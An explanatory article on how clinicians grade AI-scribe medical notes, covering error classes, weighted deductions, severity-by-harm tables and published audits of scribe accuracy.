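# Scoring manuals for AI-written medical documents: weighted deductions, error severity and agreement between clinicians

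## AI-written medical documents and how clinicians grade them

A scoring manual for AI-written medical documents is a set of rules for the clinicians, called raters, who check them. The rules cover how to find the errors in a draft, how to grade each error by the harm it could do to the patient, and how many points to deduct for it. Raters subtract these points from a maximum, usually 100, to get the document's score.

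The most familiar of these documents is the consultation note, a doctor's record of what a patient reported, what the examination found and what happens next. An AI scribe is software that records the conversation and drafts that note. About 40 per cent of GPs in the UK say they have used one, according to the Usher Institute's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients experiences*. The same products increasingly draft other documents. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance from the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices, includes the example of software that writes letters and discharge summaries (accounts of a hospital stay for use after the patient goes home) from conversations and the electronic patient record. Developers have also built systems that summarise an emergency department visit for the next team or draft radiology reports, the written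 findings from a scan. A rater needs a different source to check each type of document: a recording for the consultation note, weeks of hospital records for the discharge summary, and the scan for the radiology report.

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists the stages of an AI scribe's work. A microphone records the consultation, and speech recognition software transcribes it. A large language model, a program trained on very large quantities of text to generate new text, then condenses the transcript into a note, often using a template. The product may also write a referral letter, attach clinical codes or fill in fields of the patient's record. Mistakes can enter at any stage. Speech recognition can get a drug name wrong, and is less accurate with some accents and speech impairments. The language model can record a patient's hypothetical remark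 as a confirmed diagnosis (NHS England's example) or leave out something the next clinician needs.

Clinicians are expected to check an AI-written draft before it enters the record. NHS England tells organisations to make sure users review and approve every output before acting on it. Sarah Townley of the Medical Protection Society, quoted in Healthcare Management's *Eight in ten people want right to give consent*, advises doctors that they are responsible for notes that transcription software produces. The check is important because the MHRA does not count a scribe that only transcribes and summarises as a medical device, so device regulations do not apply to it. According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, doctors and patient advocates have objected that this leaves doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have not been trained to assess. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) is concerned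 that responsibility will fall on individual clinicians and hospital trusts.

### What goes wrong

Patients have started to find errors in AI-written notes themselves. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), from Healthwatch England, the country's statutory patient watchdog, draws on a commissioned poll of 4,039 adults and 44 accounts that people volunteered. One patient, a healthcare professional, had to point out a wrong diagnosis in a summary, which was eventually corrected and explained as a typo. Another, who has a communication disability, found that the AI-generated notes on the NHS app did not match what they remembered or had meant to say. The accounts also included praise, with one person finding a clinic letter more accurate than some earlier ones. In the poll, 69% said they would feel more comfortable with AI scribes if the clinician clearly committed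 to checking the content.

More cases came out at the end of August. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, describes four from a further Healthwatch England warning:

- A test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient heard that they had the condition.
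- A scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that has a similar name.
- A summary left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication.
- A note recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac. The doctor had neither prescribed it nor discussed it.

The missing migraine instruction is called an omission, because the document leaves out a fact from the source that it should contain. The Prozac instruction is called a fabrication, or in many papers a hallucination, because the source does not support it.

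Stories from volunteers cannot show how often any of this happens. Healthwatch England considers it unclear whether scribes lead to more or fewer inaccuracies than notes clinicians write themselves.

Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's purchasing agency, gave every company bidding to supply AI scribes the same two simulated consultations, and medical professionals checked the resulting notes. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), 12 of the 20 approved scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine fabricated content, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned. Seventeen missed key details of the patient's mental health problems in at least one of the two notes. With only two recordings per product, these figures show how many products made errors but give little indication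 of what percentage of notes would contain one. They may also understate the errors, since the companies generated the notes out of the evaluators' sight and could have run the recordings several times.

### Two ways to grade the same note

Suppose a woman with heart failure sees her doctor, who tells her to take 40 mg of furosemide each morning to clear excess fluid. The AI scribe produces an admirable note. The history is in order, the examination findings are under the right headings and the plan is short. But the plan gives the dose as 20 mg. (The case is invented.)

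One way to grade this note is with a rating scale, a form on which the rater gives each quality an overall mark, usually from 1 to 5. The best known is PDQI-9, the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, which dates from 2012. Its nine qualities are up-to-date, accurate, thorough, useful, organised, concise, synthesised, internally consistent and cohesive. A rater who catches the wrong dose might give the note 2 for accuracy and 5 for everything else, a total of 42 out of 45. A stricter rater might also give it 2 for usefulness, which lowers the total to 39. A plainer note with the correct dose and a 4 for every quality would get 36. The note with the wrong dose, which could put the patient back in hospital, scores higher with either rater because high marks for qualities such as organisation offset the dosing error.

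The other way is a deduction scheme, which scores individual errors rather than an overall impression. The rater checks the note against the recording, writes down each error ("furosemide 20 mg; doctor said 40 mg"), grades its severity and subtracts the points the manual assigns to that grade. AHDI's *Healthcare Documentation Quality Assessment and Management Best Practices* (2025), a US manual for medical transcription, classes a wrong dose as a critical error and deducts three points. A note with that one error scores 97 and fails, because the recommended minimum is 98.

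The deduction scheme adds a written entry, which a second person can check against the recording in under a minute, and a pass mark set so that one such entry is enough to fail the note. With a 2 for accuracy, a second person has nothing specific to look up. The totals alone don't show this difference, and 97 out of 100 just looks better than 42 out of 45.

Deduction schemes can miss excessive length and poor organisation. A note that reproduces every remark of a twenty-minute conversation over three pages may contain no error and score 100, but a doctor on a night shift would still struggle to use it. The rating scale covers such faults with the items "concise" and "organised". To penalise them, a manual has to define them as errors and assign each a deduction, or keep a short rating scale alongside the deductions.

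*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Summarization Tasks in the Medical Domain* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes other methods researchers have used, including scores based on yes-or-no questions, counts of specified errors, and exam-style marking that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones. Another is edit distance, which measures how much an evaluator has to change a draft to make it acceptable. One common version counts the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed. Correcting the halved dose in the furosemide note takes one replacement, a 4 for a 2. By this measure the error is no larger than a one-letter spelling mistake, which is a reason to grade errors by harm instead of size.

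The sharpest criticism of rating scales comes from researchers at Suki, which has a commercial interest because it makes an AI scribe and is developing its own evaluation method. In a white paper described in Fierce Healthcare's *As AI scribe adoption grows*, they argue that overall marks are the wrong tool for finding invented doses or missing diagnoses. The furosemide example suggests they may be right, and Croxford and colleagues, who work at the University of Wisconsin and the records company Epic, likewise observe that the established scales were designed for notes written by people. But Suki's own reviewers, working through 84 paired notes, disagreed about what counts as a hallucination. That disagreement affects a deduction scheme at least as much as a rating scale, because reviewers must decide whether to deduct points for each disputed sentence.

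### Where the deduction scheme comes from

For decades before AI wrote medical documents, transcriptionists typed them from doctors' dictation, and the services that employed the transcriptionists needed to know whether each report matched the recording. AHDI, the Association for Healthcare Documentation Integrity, published its practices in July 2010 with contributions from AHIMA, the American Health Information Management Association, citing the lack of structured quality assurance in the field. The 2017 edition also covered documents that clinicians write themselves. The 2025 revision moved that material into a separate auditing guide and expanded the error definitions and scoring methods.

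The core method is simple enough to carry over to AI-written documents. A reviewer compares the report with the voice file, or with the patient's medical record if there is no audio, sorts each error into a category and subtracts its value from the score. AHDI suggests the categories and accepts that organisations will differ over which errors are critical.

Grading an AI scribe differs from grading a transcriptionist in two ways. A transcriptionist had to preserve what the doctor dictated, so a missing sentence was clearly a mistake. An AI scribe has to leave out most of a conversation, and the rater must decide which omissions matter. The score also serves a different purpose. AHDI's reviews are largely used to train and assess staff. Reviewers explain each error to the person who made it, cite a reference, and let that person challenge the finding. An AI scribe cannot contest a deduction,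 and reviewers do not coach it. Its score instead informs decisions about whether to buy, release or keep using the product.

### From source to decision

To get from a draft to a decision of that kind, a manual's author has to settle six things in order.

| Link | What the author must settle | In the furosemide note |
|---|---|---|
| Source | What raters check the document against | The recording of the consultation |
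| Error | What counts as a mistake, and as one mistake | "20 mg" where the doctor said 40 mg |
| Severity grade | How much harm the error could do | Critical: she could take half her dose |
| Weight | How many points each grade or type of error costs | 3, on AHDI's values |
| Score | How the deductions combine | 100 − 3 = 97 |
| Decision | What follows from the score | Below 98, so the note fails |

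A mistake in an early step of scoring undermines the steps after it. If the practice has deleted the recording, the rater can check the note only against the patient's record, which still lists last month's dose of 20 mg. The note matches the record, so the rater misses the wrong dose and the note scores 100. This is why AHDI wants reviews finished before anyone deletes the audio, and why NHS England's list of questions for buyers includes how long a product keeps its recordings and transcripts. The later steps matter just as much. If the manual's deduction for a wrong dose were only one point, the same rater could find the error and grade it just as severely, but the note would still pass with 99.

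### Who uses the result

A hospital choosing an AI scribe needs to compare several products on the same consultations and reject any that fall below a minimum accuracy, whatever their other merits. Ontario compared scribes on the same consultations but set no minimum accuracy score. The accuracy of the notes was worth 20 of the 530 available points, while a presence in Ontario was worth 159. Approval took 371 points, so a company could score zero for accuracy and still be approved. The 20 approved companies averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy. The Auditor General of Ontario recommended giving accuracy more weight and setting a minimum score. Even an excellent scoring manual would have made little difference under these purchasing rules, because the accuracy score barely affected the decision.

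A developer deciding whether to release a new version needs each error located in its sentence and labelled by type, across enough notes to distinguish a real improvement from chance. A total score alone is of little help because a 97, for example, does not show whether speech recognition got the dose wrong or the language model altered a correct transcript, and these faults need different fixes. In the white paper that Fierce Healthcare covered, Suki's researchers similarly ask for sentence-by-sentence error detection, published figures for agreement between raters, and a statistical procedure for release decisions.

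Once a product is in use, a hospital's safety team looks for the rare dangerous note. NHS England expects organisations to keep a hazard log, audit the documentation continuously, review incident reports, and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. It also warns that performance may vary with accents, speech disorders and English as a second language, so the team needs separate results for those patients. Incident reports alone may not be enough. HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, opened an inquiry into hospital scribes after finding signs that the routes for reporting AI-related incidents are immature. The findings are due in summer 2027, according to HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*.

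Average scores can hide serious errors. If each of a hundred notes loses one point for a misspelled name, the average is 99. If 67 notes in a second hundred are perfect and the remaining 33 each lose three points for a wrong dose, the average still rounds to 99, but 33 patients have the wrong dose in their records.

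## What counts as one error

Any two raters would count the wrong dose in the furosemide note as one error. But if a scribe repeats a wrong dose in three places, or names a diagnosis that the doctor only hinted at, two careful raters can reach different totals even before they consider harm. A manual therefore has to define what counts as one error before it sets how many points to deduct.

### Four classes of error

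Hose, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI*, developed a classification of AI errors and tried it on a chatbot for patients and an AI scribe. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, used the classification's four classes of output error to audit two commercial scribes. Medical residents read aloud scripts adapted from 11 real outpatient visits, then found 127 errors in 31 of the 44 notes the scribes drafted. Two reviewers classified each error separately, then discussed their disagreements.

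| Class | The rater's test | Example from Biro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The source contains a fact the note should include, and the note lacks it | An ear examination that does not give the side |
| Addition | The note contains a statement with no basis in the source | A medication for flare-ups that the patient had not talked about |
| Wrong output | The source contains the fact, and the note changes it | Contrast dye linked to the wrong test |
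| Irrelevant or misplaced text | The statement is true but does not belong in the note, or belongs under another heading | Repeated mentions of steroid injections that did not matter |

The halved furosemide dose is a wrong output by these tests, and the invented Prozac instruction is an addition, the class that covers fabrications. The tests are slightly narrower than the published definitions, which include "inappropriate or irrelevant information" under addition, so a true but irrelevant remark could go in either the second or fourth class. Asking whether the source supports the statement removes this overlap.

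Other audits divide errors differently. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) used omission, commission and partially correct. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) used omissions, factual inaccuracies and hallucinations. Anderson's commission class includes both additions and many wrong outputs, so readers cannot separate the two in the published results. A manual should keep the finer classes if its results will be compared with earlier audits, because fine classes are easy to merge later but merged ones cannot be split.

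### A census of three scribes

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which they call A, B and C. Of the consultations, 57 were recorded UK primary care consultations between clinicians and actors, and 45 were simulated US outpatient visits. The researchers wrote the other 40, and in 30 of those they planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. Scribe A produced two notes per consultation and the others produced one each. With a few notes missing, the total was 565.

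An AI model searched each note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of mistake, such as a wrong dose, and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to keep. Two AI models from different companies then checked each of the 5,898 against the full transcript, with instructions to refute it if they could defensibly do so. A candidate survived if both models upheld it, or if they split and a third model upheld it. About one in ten survived, leaving 618 errors.

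At least one of these verified findings appeared in 177 of the 565 notes, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). This figure depends heavily on the mix of consultations, since the rate was 43.4% for the UK recordings, 28.3% for the US visits and below 20% for the consultations the researchers wrote. The rate was 21.3% for Scribe A, 40.4% for Scribe B and 42.3% for Scribe C. Fox and colleagues decline to rank the three because Scribe A received transcripts while the other two received audio.

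Two clinicians checked samples of candidate errors without knowing which ones the models had verified. A physician who co-wrote the paper upheld 20 of 21 verified findings, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. This agreement is weak evidence because the clinicians also accepted all 13 candidates in the samples that the models had rejected. Either the models rejected many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree with whatever someone has flagged. Fox and colleagues cannot rule out the second explanation, but they treat 31.3% as the strict end of a range, and one of the same models flagged nearly every note in a sample when given a more lenient instruction. The researchers work for Composo, which sells evaluation tools, though they used none of its products for the census.

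Wrong outputs made up 33.5% of the 618 findings, additions 29.3%, omissions 23.1% and irrelevant or misplaced text 7.4%. The remaining 6.6% did not fit the automatic sorting. The researchers also grouped the findings by similarity, which gives a better idea of what a rater will see.

The largest group, 111 findings from 33 consultations, concerns allergies and medication. A doctor told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note gave 500 mg four times a day, half the maximum dose. Another note listed nifedipine, a blood pressure drug, instead of the ibuprofen a patient took for menstrual cramps. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead someone to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

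Invented identity comes next, with 93 findings from 34 consultations. One patient gave his name as John Smith, and the scribe called him "a 32-year-old woman". Another patient's name was inaudible, and the scribe wrote "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. The test partly caused these errors, because the scribes had no patient record to take a name from. Excluding the invented identities and 44 findings in which a scribe turned a word like "yesterday" into a calendar date lowers the share of affected notes to 24.8%.

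Another 42 findings come from ten consultations in which the doctor did not examine the patient, some of them held by telephone. Scribes B and C wrote these up as if the doctor had done an examination. In one, the doctor says aloud that they would normally examine the patient at this point but cannot, but the note has a physical examination section describing the rash. The description may be accurate, since the patient gave it, but the next reader will believe that a doctor saw the rash. A manual therefore has to require raters to check who observed something as well as what they observed.

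One problem was specific to Scribe A. In 53 findings, the scribe left out a working diagnosis that the doctor had told the patient, such as gastroenteritis, but kept the advice that followed from it. This happened with both of its note templates, which suggests that the cause was the product's note layout more than a series of separate slips.

### Inference

Doctors do not say everything that belongs in a note. If a patient "gets breathless when climbing stairs" and the note has "dyspnea on exertion", no sensible rater would mark it down. Scoring is harder when the note contains a conclusion that nobody voiced.

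In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) propose five tiers for judging the claims in a note. They accept direct statements, paraphrases (including generic names for branded drugs) and reasonable clinical inferences, but reject speculation with no basis in the conversation and anything that contradicts it. They also had an AI reviewer check notes from 100 consultations, claim by claim. It flagged 35.2% of claims on average when it had to flag everything the transcript did not state outright, and 9.1% when it could accept reasonable inferences, which was close to the human annotators' 10.4%.

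Inference explains only part of the drop. The strict reviewer had also been flagging plain synonyms, such as "emesis" for vomiting, and the second reviewer had a medical knowledge base and could look for support anywhere in the consultation. The AI and the humans had similar averages but may have flagged different claims. The researchers work for Augnito, a clinical documentation company, which benefits from a rule that leads to lower error counts. Even so, the experiment shows that when a manual has no rule on inference, a large part of the error count depends on each rater's own judgment.

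The paper's sample case shows how hard it can be to tell a valid inference from an error. A man who has taken ibuprofen daily for six months has burning stomach pain after meals. The doctor stops the ibuprofen, starts an acid-reducing drug and orders a test for a bacterium "that can cause ulcers". The doctor never says the man has an ulcer, but the note's assessment reads "Peptic ulcer disease" (PUD). Vachhani and colleagues count this as a valid inference, and most clinicians would probably suspect an ulcer too. But the example in their table of tiers is "Likely PUD". The note omits "likely", so anyone who reads it later will see an established diagnosis.

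The same note has other problems of this kind. The patient smoked for about fifteen years, and the note records a "15 pack-year history", which assumes a pack a day, although nobody asked how much the patient smoked. The second reviewer accepted "Alert, in no acute distress" as a standard phrase for a patient with normal vital signs, but nobody measures vital signs in the transcript. If reviewers accept stock phrases on that basis, the note of a telephone consultation could soon include an examination that never happened.

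Accepting inferences is riskiest in the plan section of a note. Under the framework, reviewers must reject any test the transcript does not mention, yet the paper also lists an order for an HbA1c, a blood test for diabetes, among the inferences that the strict reviewer wrongly flagged. If the doctor never ordered the test, the next clinician to read the note may still expect a result.

Although Vachhani and colleagues fairly warn that penalising valid inference could push developers towards literal notes that leave out the clinical reasoning, that reasoning is supposed to be the doctor's. Fox and colleagues report that Australia's regulator treats a scribe as a medical device if it generates a diagnosis the clinician did not state, so a manual that gives full credit for unstated diagnoses would reward a product for doing what makes it a medical device.

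A workable rule is to accept any rewording that keeps the meaning. An unstated diagnosis is acceptable only if the doctor's actions point to it and the note marks it as provisional. Examination findings, drugs, doses, tests and instructions need direct support in the source, even if they sound reasonable.

### Misplaced facts and withdrawn remarks

Suppose a patient mentions a rash from penicillin, and the note includes it in the history but leaves the allergy section blank. A rater who searches the whole note will find the allergy and record no error, while one who checks each section will record an omission.

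Researchers have taken both approaches. The models in the census treated a fact as present if it appeared anywhere in the note. One of the two models that had checked the candidate omissions later reviewed 40 that had been rejected and attributed ten of the rejections to this rule, though an earlier check of 15 had found none. Fox and colleagues contrast their approach with annotation schemes that require each fact to appear in a particular section. The choice comes up often because the same fact is often repeated within a note. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to the census, reports that 32% of the 1,791 facts it traced appeared in more than one place in the same note.

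Headings matter most where readers go straight to them. A doctor about to prescribe will look at the allergy section and may not read the history. The manual can include a short list of facts that must appear in a fixed place, such as allergies, current medication and follow-up arrangements. If one of these appears only somewhere else, the rater records misplaced text. Other facts can appear anywhere in the note. If the allergy section reads "none known" while the history mentions the penicillin rash, the rater should record a wrong output, because the section contains a false statement.

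Withdrawn remarks need a separate rule. In one of the census consultations, the doctor proposes a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, and immediately takes it back, saying "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". The note reads "Thumb spica applied". Fox and colleagues could not place this error in any of their published categories. The doctor did mention the splint, so the scribe did not invent it, and a rater who searches the transcript for "thumb spica" will find it and may miss the error.

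Raters should judge the note against the last version the doctor settled on. The doctor settled on a brace and the note records a splint, so this is a wrong output. One consultation cannot show how common this mistake is, but related mistakes appeared in more consultations. In 32 findings from 11 consultations, a scribe recorded a planned investigation as already done, such as an ECG that reception had still to arrange. In another 14 findings, it recorded options as orders, so that a choice between two antibiotics became two prescriptions. Raters need to check in the source whether the doctor considered, planned, carried out or dropped each action, and whether the note records the same status. The reason for dropping an action can still belong in the note. If a doctor starts to suggest ibuprofen but stops because of the patient's ulcer, the next prescriber would want to know.

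### Which missing facts were required

A consultation contains far more information than a note should. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of AI-written discharge instructions, counts missing information as an omission only if the reference text contains it and the patient needs it for safe and effective care. Judging whether information is needed causes most of the difficulty. In the review of 40 rejected omission candidates, the AI reviewer attributed 17 rejections to the fact not being important enough and another nine to that kind of note not requiring it.

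One solution is to ask the physician who saw the patient. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) had 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis assess 356 drafts of their own notes. The form asked whether the draft left out anything the physician would have included. This method is appealing because the form took a median of only 38 seconds to fill in. But the standard varies by physician, and the physicians were working from memory, typically about four hours after the visit.

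Anderson and colleagues marked notes from five scribes against lists that two clinical experts had drawn up in advance, one for each of 14 simulated visits. On average, 26.3% of the listed elements were missing or wrong. Setting the list in advance is the fairest way to compare products, because nobody can decide after reading a draft that a missing fact did not matter. But somebody has to write a list for every consultation, so the method suits a purchasing exercise better than a monthly audit.

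Fact-listing methods start from the transcript. MED-OMIT, which Schumacher and colleagues developed for medical summaries, lists the facts in a conversation, weights them by importance and checks which ones the summary lacks. Fox and colleagues built their answer keys in a similar way. They tested an AI model on consultations they had written themselves, and its lists included 646 of the 650 facts the human authors had written down. After they separated core facts from background, consultations averaged between 25 and 33 core facts, depending on the source. They point out that a good concise note can leave some of these out. A fact list therefore shows the rater possible omissions, but someone still has to decide which facts the note needed.

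If a clinician's own note were the standard instead of the list, a scribe would lose points for correctly recording something the clinician had forgotten. Fox and colleagues had AI models compare 98 clinicians' notes from two public datasets with their transcripts, and every note contained at least one material discrepancy. The averages were 10.7 per note in one dataset and 7.1 in the other.

Listing facts first also helps AI reviewers find omissions. When Fox and colleagues asked models to score notes for faults in general, the models did little better than chance at telling a note with a missing fact from a complete one, though they were good at spotting added or altered content. Two methods that listed the facts and checked them one by one did better, but caught only 24.6% and 36.9% of the notes with omissions. People may not have the same difficulty. Biro and colleagues expected clinicians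 to find omissions the hardest errors to notice, because they have to remember what is missing, but Fox and colleagues cite a later experiment in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. For human raters, the main benefit of a list is that they all look for the same facts.

In a practical version, one clinician goes through the recording before seeing the draft and marks the facts the next clinician would need to treat the patient safely. For the furosemide visit, those might be the drug, the dose, the reason for it and when the patient should come back.

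### One mistake in three places

The 618 findings in the census include some errors more than once, because the twelve searches ran separately. A wrong dose, for example, could be found once as a wrong dose and again as a contradiction with another part of the note. To estimate the number of distinct errors, Fox and colleagues had an AI model group findings that a single correction to the note would resolve, which gave about 265 errors. The researchers checked 24 of the 167 groups that combined several findings and judged all 24 defensible. A cruder method, based on how similar the descriptions were, gave between 352 and 529 errors.

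Counting repeats of the same error inflated some categories more than others. The 93 identity findings represented 49 distinct errors, the 42 invented examination findings represented 13, and the 11 thumb spica findings represented two. The share of notes with at least one finding is the only measure that repeats don't change.

A rater working through a note section by section can count the same error more than once, as the twelve searches did. Suppose the scribe wrongly puts furosemide 20 mg in the medication list, the plan and the instructions to the patient. Deducting three points for each instance gives a score of 91, and deducting them once gives 97. Both scores are below AHDI's pass mark of 98. With a smaller error, the counting method can decide whether the note passes. If the deduction for a misspelled name is one point, a note with the same misspelling in three places scores 97 and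 fails when each instance is counted, but scores 99 and passes when the error is counted once.

One wrong fact should count as one error per document, however many times the document repeats it. The rater should list every place it appears, so that whoever corrects the draft can find them all, and grade its severity by the place where it could do the most harm. Repetition can make an error more dangerous, because each instance seems to confirm the others, so the rater should consider a higher severity grade for a repeated error.

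A few cases need spelling out:

- If the dose is right in one section and wrong in another, the rater records the wrong dose and does not add a separate error for the contradiction.
- When a scribe replaces one drug with another, as with the ibuprofen and nifedipine, that is one wrong output, even though one drug is missing and another has appeared.
- If the note also claims that the doctor reduced the furosemide today, that is a second error. Correcting the number to 40 mg would leave a false account of the visit.
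- An error that appears in both the consultation note and the referral letter counts once in each, since each document has its own reader and its own score.

Some errors still fit more than one class. *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, a study of AI-written checklists for discussing the cost of knee replacement, assigns each safety problem to one category according to the main risk it poses. A scoring manual can use the same rule.

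### What to divide by

The share of errors that are omissions varies widely across published audits. Omissions made up 54% of the errors from one of the two scribes that Biro and colleagues tested and 83% from the other. Anderson and colleagues reported 76.3%, and Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024) reported 86.3% in *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*. The census figure is 23.1%.

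All of these are shares of errors, so different denominators cannot explain the spread. Some of it comes from the products, since the same reviewers found a 29-percentage-point gap between Biro's two scribes. Much of the rest may come from the counting rules. Anderson's raters ticked off a list of elements, which makes every missing one visible, while the models in the census could discount an omission as unimportant or find the fact under another heading.

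The share of errors that are omissions is also a poor measure of how often a scribe leaves things out. Suppose a scribe's notes contain ten omissions and two fabrications, so that omissions are 83% of its errors. If a new version makes the same ten omissions but ten fabrications, the share falls to 50%, so the omission figure looks better even though the product is worse.

Other studies divide by something else entirely. Taylor and colleagues report omissions in 18% of notes. Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, checked 2,160 separate data points in simulated medication histories and found 46 errors, ten of them omissions. The same results look quite different depending on the denominator:

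| Study | Omissions as a share of errors | Omissions by another denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | 45% (64 of 142) | 18% of notes (64 of 356) |
| Fox and colleagues | 23.1% (143 of 618) | 15.4% of notes |
| Menz and colleagues | 22% (10 of 46) | 0.5% of data points (10 of 2,160) |

The first two results are far apart as shares of errors but nearly agree as shares of notes. That agreement may be partly coincidence, since physicians judged their own notes in one study and AI models did the counting in the other. Taylor's form also recorded only whether a note had an omission, so a note missing three facts counts once.

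Fox and colleagues quote Asgari and colleagues' rates of 1.47% for hallucinations and 3.45% for omissions. The hallucination rate is a share of the sentences in the notes, while the omission rate is a share of the sentences in the transcripts, so adding them together would not give a total error rate.

A hospital comparing scribes should ask for the number of distinct errors per note and the share of notes with at least one error, both broken down by class. For omissions, the most useful figure is the number of missing facts divided by the number the note should have contained. If raters marked 30 facts as required and the draft lacks three, the omission rate is 10%, regardless of how many things the scribe made up.

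## Grading an error by the harm it could cause

Suppose two AI scribes each draft a note of the same visit by a 58-year-old man with a chest infection. The first note says his cough began on Tuesday instead of Wednesday, calls him a plumber when he is an electrician, and misspells his daughter's name. The second says he has no known allergies, although he told the doctor that penicillin makes his throat swell. It also leaves out the advice to call an ambulance if he struggles to breathe, and lists a chest X-ray as done when reception has not booked it yet.

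A manual that only counts errors would give the same score to two notes with three errors each, even if the errors in one would do the patient no harm if the doctor signed it unread, while the other left out his penicillin allergy. That omission could put him in intensive care the next time someone prescribes amoxicillin, which is a penicillin.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, recruited 50 doctors to check 450 notes from 18 experiments with the language model GPT-4. Two doctors checked each note, comparing its sentences with the transcript (12,999 sentences across all the notes) and then looking for anything relevant that the note had left out. They marked an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected, and as minor otherwise. A senior clinician settled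 disagreements.

The doctors found hallucinations in 191 sentences, of which 84 (44%) were major. Hallucinations included both invented statements and ones that contradicted the transcript. Of the 1,712 transcript sentences that the notes wrongly omitted, 286 (16.7%) were major. Asgari and colleagues emphasise that a hallucination was much more likely to be major than an omission. But omissions were so common that they made up 77% of major errors.

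Grading can even reverse a comparison. In one experiment, GPT-4 first broke the transcript into separate facts, and the 25 notes it then wrote had 235 omissions, 47 of them major. In another, it filled in a fixed structure for the electronic record. Those notes had only 191 omissions, but 61 were major. (The first method also produced far more hallucinations, so it was hardly the better choice overall.)

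Severity grades can also make a product look better than it is. Asgari and colleagues, who all worked for the scribe company Tortus, conclude that their best versions made fewer errors than clinicians do. One of those versions had 10 major omissions in 25 notes, or 0.4 per note. They compared this with a published figure of four omissions per clinician-written note, which was not limited to major omissions. With its 74 minor omissions included, the version averaged 3.4 omissions per note, much closer to the clinicians' figure.

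Few studies grade harm. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on AI-written medical summaries, cites a review by Bednarczyk and colleagues in which only one of 30 studies analysed how errors might harm patients.

### Harm, likelihood and the chance of being caught

A rater who calls an error serious may mean that it could do great harm, that harm is likely, or that nobody will notice it in time. Many definitions of severity mix these up.

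The halved dose of 20 mg in the furosemide note could do considerable harm by putting the patient back in hospital. How likely that is depends on what people do with the note. If the pharmacy works from a separate prescription with the right dose, she may be fine until somebody renews her medication from the note. The error is also hard to spot because 20 mg is an ordinary dose of furosemide, whereas a pharmacist who saw 4,000 mg would have called the surgery to check.

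The census of three scribes includes both obvious and plausible errors. One note gave a patient's temperature as 13.7°C, which no clinician would believe. The halved paracetamol dose looked like a normal prescription, and the invented calendar dates looked like careful record-keeping. Fox and colleagues expect readers to miss such plausible errors, but they inferred this from the errors themselves and did not test what clinicians catch.

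Grading an obvious error as less severe because someone will correct it gives the product credit for the clinician's vigilance, which may not last. Fox and colleagues report that delegates at an MHRA workshop described clinicians checking less as a product proves reliable. They also cite a vendor's preprint in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. The software may have flagged too much, but the gap is large enough that manual writers should not assume the signing doctor will catch an error.

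The simplest solution is for raters to grade every error as if nobody will correct it, as Asgari's doctors did. Raters can still tick a separate box for errors that look plausible, so that the hospital's safety team knows which errors to warn clinicians about.

### Combining severity and likelihood

Makers of medical devices rate risk with a table that combines severity and likelihood, and Asgari and colleagues adapted this method to assess the major errors in their study. The table has five levels of severity, from minor (such as a brief injury to one patient) to catastrophic (such as the deaths of several), and five levels of likelihood. Each combination has a risk rating, so an error that could kill but hardly ever occurs can rank below a common one that does moderate harm.

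They measure likelihood by how often a type of error appears in the notes. Above 90% is very high, 10% to 60% is medium and below 1% is very low. This helps a developer decide which fault to fix first. But a rater who sees a wrong dose already knows that the error has occurred, and needs to judge how likely it is to harm this patient if it isn't corrected.

The consequence levels need changing as well. The catastrophic level applies only when more than one patient is affected, so an error in a single note would rarely reach it. The death of one patient counts as "major", the same word the doctors used for any error that could change a diagnosis or treatment. A manual should use different words for the two.

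A table for grading errors in a single note could be much smaller. For example, graders could rate harm as likely if ordinary use of the document would lead to it, possible if one further mistake would also be needed, and remote if several would be needed.

| Worst realistic harm | Likely | Possible | Remote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or lasting injury | Critical | Critical | Moderate |
| Temporary harm or extra treatment | Critical | Moderate | Minor |
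| Inconvenience or a less useful record | Moderate | Minor | Minor |

The "remote" column is there because almost any error could lead to a death through an unlikely chain of events. For example, a misspelled street name could send a cancer referral to the wrong house, and nobody might follow it up. If raters ignored likelihood, a conscientious one could grade every typing mistake as critical. Errors in the top row are still graded at least moderate, because a small chance of death deserves more attention than a small chance of a wasted phone call.

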